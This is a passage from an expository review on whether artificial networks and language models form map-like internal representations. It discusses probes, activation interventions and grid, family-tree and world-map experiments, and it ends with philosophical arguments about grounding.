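where each λ is the amount of variation in one independent direction. Four directions with a variation of 1 each give 16/4 = 4. If one direction has 3.7 and the others have 0.1 each, the ratio is about 1.2, because the activity is almost one-dimensional. Networks with higher ratios predicted the mouse neurons better. The researchers cautioned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence, but two other groups found the same relationship in models of vision and hearing. A good fit to neurons is therefore weak evidence that a network shares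 the brain's map, unless it beats an equally varied network that has no map.

### Place cells in a network that recognises objects

Position can affect a unit's activity even in a network not designed for navigation. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love tested object-recognition networks, some trained on photographs and others untrained, with random weights. They showed the networks views of a virtual room from 289 locations, facing 24 directions at each. Neither kind of network had learned anything about the room.

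Many units met the study's criteria for place cells, head direction cells or border cells, and many met more than one. This is not very surprising, because nearby spots in a room offer similar views. A unit that responds to a pattern on a wall will therefore be more active in the part of the room where that pattern is prominent.

The researchers then trained a probe, a simple model that estimates a variable from a network's internal activity. After training on views from 30 per cent of the locations, the probe could estimate the agent's position, heading and distance from the nearest wall at the remaining locations far better than chance, even when the network was untrained. Leaving out the units that looked most like place cells made little difference to estimates of position, and no more than leaving out the same number of units at random. The results for heading and distance from the wall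 were similar. Luo, Mok and Love conclude that spatial cell types may be both inevitable in complex systems and unnecessary for spatial cognition.

The first half of this conclusion is well supported if place cells are defined loosely, but a referee pointed out that most of the spatial units also depended on the direction the agent faced. Units that responded to place regardless of direction, as place cells typically do in an open arena, were a small minority and had weaker place fields than those in the brain. The study did not test for grid cells, which would be much harder to explain as responses to a view.

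The claim that such cells are unnecessary is stronger than the exclusion test supports. After removing units, the researchers trained a new probe on the ones that remained, so the test shows that other units also contain information about position. If a later stage of a network relied only on the place-like units, removing them could ruin its performance even though position could still be decoded from the other units. The referee wanted to see how removing the tuned units from a network that navigates affects its navigation.

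Luo, Mok and Love answered that they were offering their networks as a null hypothesis, a baseline that claims about special cells should have to improve on, and not as a model of the brain. This is the most useful way to read the study, because if an untrained network passes a test for place cells, passing that test shows very little about any other network.

### Tuning, geometry, probes and use

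Arguments about maps in networks often fail to distinguish four kinds of evidence: the tuning of single units, the geometry of the whole population's activity, the information a probe can read, and the structure the network uses. A small example shows how these can differ. Two networks each have four units, with peaks at places 1 to 4 of the corridor, but the fields are narrow in one network and overlap in the other.

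| Place | Activity with narrow fields | Distance from pattern at place 1 | Activity with overlapping fields | Distance from pattern at place 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.4 | (1, 2, 1, 0) | 1.7 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.4 | (0, 1, 2, 1) | 3.0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.4 | (0, 0, 1, 2) | 3.2 |

Every unit in both networks looks like a place cell, and a probe can decode the exact place from either network. But in the network with narrow fields, the pattern for place 1 is equally far from all the others, so nothing in the patterns corresponds to the order of the places. In the other network, places that are further apart have more different patterns. A rotation that mixed the four units' activities would preserve all these distances, and the probe would still work, but each unit might no longer have a single field. A population can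 therefore have the right geometry without any place-like units.

| Evidence | What we can infer | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A unit has a place-like or grid-like field | Its activity varies with position in the conditions tested | Whether relations among units match relations among places |
| Distances between activity patterns match distances between places | There is a structural correspondence | Whether later processing responds to it |
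| A probe can read position | The activity contains information about position | Whether the network ever extracts that information |
| Changing the relations changes behaviour in the way the altered map predicts | The network exploits the correspondence | Which of the things that share the structure it represents |

A missing geometry doesn't rule out a map, because the connections could encode the relations. In the earlier example of six places and a wall, removing one link changed the route but left every cell's field unchanged.

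The *No Free Lunch* paper gives a reason to expect populations to be more informative than single units. A network that tracks position needs an internal variable that changes with position, but it can spread that variable over thousands of units in many ways. Energy use, the number of neurons and evolutionary accident may determine how a brain does this, while different accidents may determine how an artificial network does. Two systems that solve the same problem may therefore share a population-level structure even if their individual units are very different. *Coherently Remapping Toroidal Cells But Not Grid Cells* (Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues, 2022) reports something similar in virtual agents, attributing their path integration to cells whose joint activity forms a torus, and not to the grid cells.

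### Predicting several steps ahead

Recurrent networks that learn to predict what they will sense next also show why spatially tuned units are not enough for a map. According to a talk on World Wide's *Building and Using a Cognitive Map*, such units arise reliably in these networks, but a map-like code appears only when the network's dynamics support prediction several steps ahead. The activity of the whole population then reflects the geometry of the environment.

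It makes sense that the length of the prediction should matter. A network can often predict the next view from the present view and movement alone, since most of the scene will stay the same. Relying on these would be enough to give its units place-like fields, as in the networks that recognise objects. But a view four steps away may have nothing in common with the present one. To predict it, the network has to combine the four moves, and, like TEM, it will do better if different routes to the same spot lead to the same internal state.

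The models in the talk also use their maps. After training, they generate paths without sensory input, and recent experience biases these paths, as it does hippocampal replay. In another model, a simulated agent had to navigate among places that looked alike. It learned quickly and adapted flexibly when it had access to the hippocampal network's activity, and it could use that activity to estimate its progress towards a remembered goal. This is better evidence than a probe provides, because part of the system itself reads the activity. But it doesn't show that the agent depends on the geometry, since four narrow place-like units would also let an agent identify which of several similar places it was in. One could test this by distorting the distances between the activity patterns while keeping the patterns distinct, and seeing whether the agent misjudges its progress.

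### Do the same doubts apply to the brain?

Recordings from a rat in one well-lit box cannot show whether a neuron with a place field is responding to the rat's location or to a view. Neuroscientists have run other tests that the object-recognition networks would fail. Place cells and head direction cells keep working in the dark, where a network that depends on images would have no useful input. When a prominent landmark moves, the preferred directions of the head direction cells all rotate together, including those that point away from the landmark. Many border cells fire whichever way the animal is facing, and they keep firing despite changes in how the wall looks.

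The evidence for population structure is also better in the brain than in trained networks. Attractor models had predicted that grid cells would keep their relations to one another across environments and during sleep, and they do. Trained networks have produced no comparably successful prediction about grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete think it highly unlikely that anyone would have predicted grid cells by training networks on path integration if neuroscientists had not already found them.

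The doubts are more serious for explanations of why the brain has grid cells. If thousands of networks can track their position without a lattice, the need to track position can't by itself explain why rats have one. Different tasks can also produce the same code, so a trained network's resemblance to a brain doesn't show what the brain's code is for. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, tested what Sorscher's theory assumes about place cells and concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Grid cells might instead have their form because several modules together can distinguish an enormous number of positions, or because errors in such a code are easy to correct.

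The evidence that the brain uses a map is stronger than the evidence for most of these networks, but by less than one might expect. Robinson and colleagues stimulated place cells in mice and showed that those cells influence behaviour. Like the silencing of Banino's units, the experiment left open whether the relations between the cells also influence behaviour. A rat or an artificial network whose place cells or units were only detectors could pass every test in this section except the last one in the table of evidence.

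## Do language models form maps without being built to?

TEM and TEM-t have separate weights for each kind of move, and path-integrating networks receive velocities as input. An ordinary language model has neither, and its architecture processes "north" like any other word. If it can still infer how places or people are related, it must have learned to do so from its training data.

### Three networks on a grid

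Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained three networks with the design of GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million adjustable numbers. The networks are language models only in their design, because their training sequences described walks on 4 × 4 grids of places. A typical sequence began "ab EAST cd SOUTH ef NORTH gh", where each pair of letters names a place. The names changed from one sequence to the next, so the networks could not learn in advance where a place was, whereas a model trained on ordinary text can learn where real cities are.

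The random-walk network learned to predict what came next in random walks of 120 steps. The shortest-path network received a walk that visited all 16 places exactly once, then had to output the shortest path between two of them. The hybrid network began as a copy of the shortest-path network and was trained further on the same task, but with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as input.

| Network | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
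|---|---|---|
| Random-walk | Over 96% of next steps correct after 30 steps of context | 98.3% of next steps correct on 5 × 5 grids |
| Shortest-path | 100% of paths correct | 3.6% of straight paths across a 5 × 5 grid correct, and none correct on the original grid after walks of other lengths |
| Hybrid | Over 97% of paths correct | 42.2% of paths correct on 5 × 5 grids and 17.4% on 6 × 6 grids |

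The random-walk network had an easier test, because several next steps are usually correct, whereas a single wrong step makes a whole path wrong. But it was also 100 per cent accurate at completing tours that visited every place and returned to the start.

The network's accuracy depended on how much of the walk it had processed. After two or three steps it was perfect, largely because the network tended to go back the way it had come, which is always a legal move. Accuracy fell to 71 per cent at around 11 steps, then recovered as the walk grew longer and the tendency to turn back disappeared. Baumgartner and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs when the network stops relying on turning back before it has processed enough of the grid to replace that strategy.

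The shortest-path network shows that a perfect score on a familiar task can mean little. Keyon Vafa and colleagues made a similar point in 2024 with transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The transformers nearly always produced legal turns, but a street map reconstructed from their routes included streets that do not exist, and they made mistakes when forced to take detours. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues reported that a transformer that accurately predicted planets' orbits failed to recover Newton's law of gravity when they adapted it to predict forces.

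### When the direction words stop mattering

Baumgartner and colleagues trained probes to read a place's two coordinates from each of the random-walk network's 12 layers. The fit (R², where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.15 at layer 1 to about 0.93 at layer 8. The probe read the two coordinates from nearly perpendicular directions in the activity, so the network could change one coordinate with little effect on the other. In the last two layers, the four central places merged into one cluster, while each corner had its own. This makes sense just before a prediction, because the central places all allow the same four moves and each corner allows a different pair.

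A probe can detect information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also altered the network's activity. They gave it loops such as "aa NORTH bb WEST cc SOUTH dd EAST", after which it should predict "aa". This is the same problem as TEM's loop from the cat back to the cat. From a chosen layer onward, they zeroed the activity at every direction word except the last. If the remaining layers still needed those words, the network would fail.

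For loops of four to 12 moves, accuracy was close to zero when they did this in the early layers and 100 per cent when they did it at layer 8 or later. By layer 8, the activity at the remaining words contained everything the network needed to close the loop. For loops of two moves, accuracy was already 65 per cent at layer 1 and 100 per cent at layer 2, because the network only has to return to the previous place. Several attention heads in layer 1 attend directly to that place.

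The first layer also turns a direction word into an instruction that works anywhere on the grid. The researchers copied the attention output at a direction word in one sequence into a second sequence that ended with a different direction. In 97.4 per cent of 1,000 trials, the network then predicted the place in the copied direction from its position in the second sequence. It predicted the next place in the first sequence in 2.2 per cent of trials, the result expected if the copied activity had contained only that place's name.

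The shortest-path and hybrid networks showed no sudden change at layer 8. They depended on the direction words through all 12 layers, even though the hybrid was trained further on random walks. But these networks had to write out a shortest path in the test, while the random-walk network only had to close a loop. Some of the difference may come from the tests rather than from how the networks keep track of places.

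The random-walk network stops needing the direction words at the same layer where coordinates become easiest to read. This is good but not conclusive evidence that the network stores something map-like. Any code that identified the right place would let the network do without the direction words, even one that gave neighbouring places unrelated patterns. A more direct test would be to shift the activity for a place along the probe's east–west direction and see whether the network behaves as if it were one place further east.

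The results may also not hold at larger scales, because the grids had only 16 places and the network is tiny by current standards. Baumgartner and colleagues do not know how its middle layers turn directions into coordinates, and they leave the failures of the shortest-path networks largely unexplained.

### Path integration or a map?

Baumgartner and colleagues describe the shortest-path networks as relying on path integration instead of a stable internal map. This description sounds incompatible with TEM, which builds its map by path integration.

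The random-walk network must also combine its moves somehow, because the place names are arbitrary and only the direction words indicate which way is north. It stores the resulting position and can use it from layer 8 onwards, whereas the other two networks seem to keep reusing the list of moves. The contrast that Baumgartner and colleagues draw amounts to storing a position versus recomputing it. In TEM's terms, the random-walk network path-integrates and therefore has a map.

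### A grid inside Llama

The random-walk network was trained on a million grids. A language model trained on ordinary text might have to learn an unfamiliar layout from a single prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, could do this. They randomly assigned common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" to the places on a 4 × 4 grid, then gave the model the words visited on a long random walk, with no direction words. From "apple bird milk sand", the model could learn only that each word was next to the previous one on the grid. It had to predict a word that was next to the last one on the grid.

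After about a thousand words, Llama puts roughly 90 per cent of its probability on legal neighbours, and its activity changes too. Park and colleagues averaged the activity for each word over the last 50 positions, then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. Plotting the words along the first two directions produced a recognisable grid at layer 26 of 32. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the plot showed a ring. Apple and orange were close together in an early layer but ended up on opposite sides when those were their positions in the ring.

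The new layout did not always replace what the model had learned in training. When Park and colleagues put the days of the week in a scrambled order around a ring, the first two directions still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, the model could follow the scrambled order once it had read enough.

To measure how well the activity matched the graph, they used the Dirichlet energy,

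E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring words and h is a word's average activity. The energy is low when neighbours have similar activity. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. They inferred that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. They also proved that if the activity minimises this energy without giving every word the same vector, the first two principal components will form a standard drawing of the graph. The grid in the plot is therefore what one would expect from any process that makes neighbouring words more alike, and the question is which process does so.

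### Is the grid a by-product?

A model can do this task without representing the grid. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, the model can predict "bird" the next time "apple" appears, and this prediction will always be legal because consecutive words in the walk are neighbours. Park and colleagues rejected this explanation because the model's accuracy did not fit a formula based on perfect recall after one or two sightings. But a real copying mechanism could be slower and less reliable than that.

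Transformers are known to contain such a mechanism, called the induction circuit. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the position after it. Induction heads then find the positions right after earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve what is there. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) switched off these heads in Llama and repeated the grid task.

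| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the activity |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Present |
| 32 strongest induction heads | About 0.40 | Present |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | About 0.30 | Disrupted |

Switching off 32 other randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy only to about 0.85. In the second row, the grid remained but the model could no longer do the task well, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions.

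Arditi proposes that the grid is a side effect of the previous-token heads. These add some of the previous word's activity to the current word's, and in a random walk the previous word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many visits, each word's activity therefore becomes a mixture of its own and its neighbours'. For example, suppose four words in a row each have a vector that is 1 in the word's own entry and 0 elsewhere. Adding the average of its neighbours' vectors to each one gives (1, 1, 0, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) and (0, 0, 1, 1), so neighbouring words now have overlapping vectors.

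| Word | Vector before | Distance from word 1 | Vector after | Distance from word 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 1.4 | (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) | 0.7 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.4 | (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 1.6 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.4 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 2.0 |

The distances now follow the order of the row, although the procedure never computes that order. When Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors and the neighbours from the 4 × 4 grid, a single round of mixing produced a grid.

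This explanation is incomplete because real attention heads transform the activity they copy. They also operate from the beginning of the text, so mixing alone does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) offers a fuller theory with two processes. As the text goes on, the activity for repeated uses of a word converges on a single cluster. From layer to layer, the clusters move into an arrangement that matches the graph. Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, also reproduced the grid and tried to reconcile the two accounts.

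Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying is only part of the explanation. They gave Llama text that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, using the same 16 words. When the text contained equal amounts of each, they found both layouts in the model's activity, in different principal components. They think a copying circuit would have blended the two. The layouts were at right angles, but this isn't additional evidence, because principal components always are. But for the ring, their measure of fit, normalised Dirichlet energy, got slightly worse with more text, rising from 0.785 in a short text to 0.828 in a long one.

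They also copied the late-layer activity at the last word of a grid text into a ring text that ended with the same word, and the model's preferences switched almost completely to the grid's neighbours. But by the late layers that activity may already contain the finished prediction, in which case the result would be the same however the model had reached that prediction. Their second intervention is better evidence. They subtracted the average activity for ring texts from the average for grid texts, and added a multiple of the difference to the activity in new ring texts. This produced about 45 per cent of the full shift towards the grid's neighbours, while random vectors of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to have a usable signal for which graph it is on, but that signal need not include the layout of either graph.

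### Can the model use the layout for anything else?

A model that has a map of the grid should be able to do more than predict the next step of a walk. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using four open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Their first test changed the task only slightly, by putting the walk in the user's message so that a few formatting tokens came between the last word and the model's prediction. The models did much worse than when they continued the walk directly, although their activity matched the grid's layout equally well in both cases.

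The second test required the models to use the layout itself. After a walk, they read examples in which each word was paired with the word two steps below it on the grid, and then had to complete a new pair. Copying from the walk would not help, because words two steps apart never occur together in it. The models did poorly, with a best result of about 40 per cent on the 4 × 4 grid. Some exceeded 75 per cent on the same grid when the researchers listed each word's coordinates, so the models could often work out the rule when given the layout in that form. The models' activity also showed the layout less clearly for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk.

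Lepori and colleagues call the layout largely "inert", meaning it is present in the activity but doesn't affect the answer. Their results fit Arditi's explanation well, because if previous-token heads produce the grid as a side effect, there is no reason to expect later parts of the model to be able to use it.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering did better, but still did not solve the task. Lepori and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some had moderate success when the words were in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Both Gemini models were essentially perfect when given the coordinates. All four models date from 2025, so the result does not establish a limit for current ones. The researchers also had no access to the models' internal activity. A model that reasons in writing might keep its map in the text it produces,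 and a plot of its activity would not show that map.

### Alice, Beth and Carol

The evidence is stronger for relations that people often describe in language. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, studied 11 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They used 14 settings, including family trees, company hierarchies, comparisons of age or height, compass directions and networks of genes. In each prompt, they stated two relationships among three things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and then asked about a relationship that might not be stated, such as whether Alice is Carol's grandmother.

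Models with more than about 10 billion parameters answered reliably in most settings. They did equally well when random strings of letters replaced the names, so their accuracy did not depend on information about the names learned in training.

To find out how the models store the relationships, Qin and colleagues recorded the activity for every word of the two statements at every layer. They then combined recordings from different prompts into what they call a mosaic, held this activity fixed, and asked the model a question. The answer shows what the model decodes from the mosaic, so no separate probe is needed.

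In the first experiment, a second prompt read "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona". The researchers took all the activity for the first "Eve" and put it in place of the activity for the first "Beth". They considered two ways in which the model might store a relationship:

- It might attach a description to the name, such as "has mother Daisy". Eve's activity would bring this description with it, and the model should say that Eve's mother is Daisy.
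- It might attach the name to a role, such as "the one in the middle". Eve would then take over Beth's role, and the model should say that Eve's mother is Alice.

The model's answer was Alice. It also gave Carol as Eve's daughter, which is more surprising because the second sentence still contained the activity for "Beth has daughter Carol". The model seems to have a single role for the person who is the daughter in one sentence and the mother in the other, since changing one of the names should have broken a connection based only on the name "Beth". When the researchers asked who Alice's daughter was, the model divided its probability between Beth and Eve, as expected if both names now belonged to that role.

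The role might just have been a position in the text, such as "the fourth word". To check, Qin and colleagues exchanged the activity for "Alice" and "Beth" so that each received the other's position encoding. They also used extra spaces to record each name at the other's original position. The model's answers barely changed in either test. The main result held in all 14 settings and in every model that could do the task.

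### Exchanging roles by addition

Qin and colleagues next asked how a name and a role combine. The simplest possibility is addition:

activity for a name in a role ≈ vector for the name + vector for the role

An example with single numbers shows what this predicts. Let Daisy be 5, Alice 3 and Carol 8, and let the first role in the family be 10 and the last role 20. Daisy's activity is 5 + 10 = 15 in the first role and 5 + 20 = 25 in the last. The difference, 10, doesn't depend on Daisy, so it should be the same for anyone. Adding 10 to Alice's value in the first role, 13, gives 23, her value in the last. Subtracting 10 from Carol's value in the last role, 28, gives 18, her value in the first.

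If the model multiplied names by roles, the same method would fail. Daisy would be 50 in the first role and 100 in the last, a difference of 50. Alice would be 30 in the first role, so adding 50 would give 80, but her correct value in the last role would be 60.

The researchers did this with the model's real activity. They recorded the activity for the same name in the first role of one prompt and the last role of another, then used the difference to alter the activity for Alice and Carol in a separate prompt. The model then answered as if Alice and Carol had changed places. This worked in most, but not all, of the settings and models.

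### Stored links or a running position?

A model could work out that Carol is Alice's granddaughter as it reads, by keeping a running record of where each new person stands in the family. This would be like path integration, with "has daughter" as a move. Or it could store the two links separately and combine them when a question requires it.

To distinguish these, Qin and colleagues used two prompts that differed only in the first relationship:

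| | First sentence | Second sentence | Carol is Alice's… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Alice has daughter Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | granddaughter |
| Second prompt | Alice has mother Beth | Beth has daughter Carol | sister |

They took the activity for the words "has daughter Carol" from the second prompt and put it into the original. If that activity included Carol's position in the whole family, it would carry over the information that she is Alice's sister. If it included only her link to Beth, the model would combine that link with the original first sentence and answer that Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The models' answers generally followed the original prompt, so the models mostly relied on stored links.

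There were exceptions, most of them in family trees. When the researchers exchanged the two prompts, Gemma-3-27B answered some questions as if it kept a running record and others as if it stored links, even though the altered activity was the same. Llama-3.1-70B also departed from the usual pattern in one test with the prompts in their original order. A conflict between two running positions would explain why Gemma-3-27B also had trouble with a question about Beth and Carol, whose relationship was the same in both prompts. Another explanation, that the copied words brought a duplicate of the first link with them, would not account for this. Plots of Llama's activity also suggest that both a running record and stored links are present. At the second "daughter", the activity depended on both relationships, while at "Carol" it depended mainly on the latest one. Qin and colleagues do not know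 why a model uses the running record for some questions and stored links for others.

### A false memory that works one way

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model that uses roles has to go from the name "Beth" to her role, then to her mother's role, then to her mother's name. Qin and colleagues looked for the steps between names and roles in the attention keys and values. They expected some key-value pairs to have a name in the key and a role in the value, and others to have the reverse.

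They tested this by replacing selected keys and values with averages over many prompts with different names, which removes information about any particular name. Gemma-3-27B could still answer when only about 1 per cent of the keys and values kept their information about names. At some stages of the process, the model could also answer from the keys and values that the researchers had discarded, so the retained ones aren't the only ones sufficient for the task.

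This let them plant a false memory. They replaced the selected values for the word "Alice" with those for "Daisy" and left the keys unchanged. The model then answered that Beth's mother was Daisy. But when asked who Alice's daughter was, it still answered Beth, because the unchanged keys still let it look up Alice. The two answers don't fit any consistent family tree.

The one-way effect depends on the type of question. When the researchers asked yes-or-no questions and edited the keys instead of the values, the model accepted both that Beth's mother was Daisy and that Daisy's daughter was Beth. A yes-or-no question already contains both names, so the model can compare their roles without turning a role back into a name.

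### How close is this to TEM?

Language models and TEM both keep the structure of a situation separate from the particular things in it. TEM's designers built this separation in, but the language models developed it through training on text. The language models are therefore better evidence that the separation is useful.

They differ in how they put structure and identity back together.

| | TEM | Language models, according to Qin and colleagues |
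|---|---|---|
| Combining a role or place with an identity | Outer product | Addition |
| Storing the combinations | One table of connections | Separate keys and values for each word |
| Finding a two-step relation | Path integration at each move | Mostly joining stored links when asked |

The first two rows are connected, because TEM adds all its memories together in one table. If it also formed each memory by addition, the total wouldn't show which items belong together. In the numerical example, Alice in the first role and Carol in the last give 13 + 28 = 41, and exchanging their roles gives 23 + 18 = 41. With multiplication, the totals differ, since 30 + 160 = 190 and 60 + 80 = 140. A transformer doesn't have this problem, because it keeps the activity for "Alice" and "Carol" at different positions in the text.

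In this respect the language models are closer to TEM-t. TEM-t's keys represent positions and its values represent objects. Similarly, some of the language models' keys represent roles and the matching values represent names. But TEM-t's designers fixed in advance what its keys and values would represent.

The difference in the third row matters more to whether the models have maps. A model that stores "Alice to Beth" and "Beth to Carol" and joins them when prompted resembles the first of Camp's three rats, whose list of steps Shea doesn't count as a structural representation. Camp and Shea would both accept a network of links as a map if activity spread through it. But with only two links to join, the experiment can't distinguish that kind of spreading activity from a search through a list. Prompts with a dozen people and several routes between them would make it easier to tell these apart.

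Baumgartner and colleagues' random-walk network is closer to TEM here, since it seems to give each place a position that later layers can use without reprocessing the moves. The difference may come from training. That network was trained only on grids, where the same few rules of movement always apply and keeping track of position helps on every long walk. A general language model is trained on text about families, companies and streets, often a sentence or two at a time, and storing links works for all of them. Nobody has tested this explanation by training the same network on both kinds of material.

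## What, if anything, are the models' maps about?

The grid that Llama built from "apple", "bird" and "sand" matched a layout that existed only in a prompt. Researchers have also found layouts inside language models that match real ones, such as the positions of cities on the Earth. But when a model is trained only on text, all its data about cities comes from what people write, and that writing has patterns of its own. The layout inside the model could therefore be about the Earth, about patterns in the writing, or about nothing.

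### A world map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark reported the best-known case in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's pretrained Llama-2 models and trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activity at the last token of each name. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the fit on names the probe had not seen was 0.91, where 1 is perfect. It was only 0.36 for places within New York City, most of which are obscure.

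Gurnee and Tegmark presented this as evidence that language models learn more than superficial statistics, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) drew the same conclusion from their results. Gurnee and Tegmark also recognized that such a probe could mislead. A model might have a separate signal for each country but no record of where the countries are. The probe could then learn to convert the signal for "in Poland" into Poland's coordinates, so the geographic information would come from the probe rather than the model.

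To check, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and tested them on that country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than the place itself. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, still far below the 0.5 expected by chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction but at the wrong location. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own layout, and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

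They also altered single units in the 7-billion-parameter model. Setting one unit to different values changed the decade that the model gave for a famous song, a film and a book. When they switched off another, most of the worst-affected predictions were ones where the next word was "Europe", as in "the highest mountain in Europe". These units clearly affect the output, but so would a unit that only signalled "this is in Europe", even if the model had no map. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes a more ambitious experiment, which shifted the activity at the end of 1,400 titles towards each year from 1950 to 2020. The shifts worked much better for some target years than for others.

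### The statistics of place names

People tend to write about neighbouring places in similar words, so a model could put those places close together without any record of where they are. To test how much this could explain, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the probe experiment with static word vectors. A static vector summarises which other words a word tends to appear with, and it stays the same whatever sentence the word is in.

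| What the probe reads | Fit (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the static vectors for the words in a name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| One static vector for each place's Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
| Activity in Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Some of the clues to longitude are easy to recognise, even though the words involved don't specify a longitude. The vectors for eastern place names are closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", and the vectors for western place names are closer to those for American universities.

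Llama-2 still does better, but mostly because it gets the country right. Guessing that every place is at the average position of its country would give a fit of about 0.96. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was only 0.36 for latitude and 0.24 for longitude. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every set of vectors, including Llama-2's activity, did worse than guessing the average coordinates. This is a harder test than leaving out one country, whose neighbours remain in the training data. His results show that a probe's success is not enough to establish that a language model has a model of the world. He does not conclude that language models lack one, and he tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B.

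Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics produce maps and timelines at all. Many word-vector methods in effect give each pair of words i and j a score of about

log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is how often the two occur near each other, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each occurs at all. Training then finds vectors whose dot products approximate these scores. Suppose each season scores 2 with itself, 1 with the seasons before and after it, and 0 with the opposite season. These vectors reproduce every score:

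| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 1, 0) |
| Summer | (1, 0, 1) |
| Autumn | (1, −1, 0) |
| Winter | (1, 0, −1) |

The last two numbers place the seasons around a circle in the right order, although the procedure received only word counts. A mirror image, with the year running backwards, would fit the counts just as well.

Karkada and colleagues prove a general version of this for word vectors, and find that the predicted shapes match the activity of large language models. When they removed every sentence in which two months occurred together, the months still formed a circle, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year.

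This robustness makes the statistics look less superficial than Gurnee and Tegmark's contrast suggests. Words about the seasons have a circular pattern because the seasons do. The world shapes the text that shapes the model, so the model matches both, and a match with either one does not show which of them the model represents.

### The octopus

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Williams (2025) takes up an argument that a text-only model cannot represent anything beyond text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made it in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow others. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the speakers.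 It can reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut and has no way to connect the word with the thing. Bender and Koller were arguing about understanding language, but Williams thinks the same problem arises for internal representations.

Anders Søgaard replied that structure could connect the octopus's words to the things they name, without direct contact, if its internal layout of the words matched the layout of the things. A 2021 study by Mostafa Abdou, Søgaard and others gives some support to the idea that text can supply such a layout. Models trained on text had similar activity for the names of similar colours, although the match was modest.

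Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière do not think that a structural match is enough. According to *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023), their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) distinguishes five kinds of grounding and treats referential grounding as the most important. A state has referential grounding when the right causal history connects it to what it is about. They hold that some models trained only on text have it, but leave open whether those models understand anything. The summary raises the fair objection that the models might be just as successful without referential grounding.

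On Williams's reading, Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul count a matching structure as a world model only if it also enables accurate planning and rewarding action in the real world. One of Jacqueline Harding's conditions is that the model uses the internal state, which a researcher can test by altering the state and checking whether the model does worse at some task. She lets the researcher choose the task. This is convenient for experiments, but the choice could decide in advance what the state is taken to represent, because a question about geography and a question about word frequencies can have the same answer. Williams therefore looks for a task that does not depend on how a researcher describes it.

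### Williams's argument

Williams applies Shea's requirement of exploitation to text-only models. His argument has five steps:

1. A match between a model's activity and the world could be a coincidence, or a by-product of a match with word statistics.
2. The match with the world helps to determine content only if later processing responds to the internal relations (causal sensitivity) and the match helps to explain the model's success (success relevance).
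3. What counts as success depends on the model's task, and its training history determines its task.
4. Training on next-token prediction makes probable text the measure of success, while training on human feedback can make truth the measure.
5. Nothing in this rules out a text-only model that represents the world, but researchers must use the right measure of success for each model and compare the rival matches.

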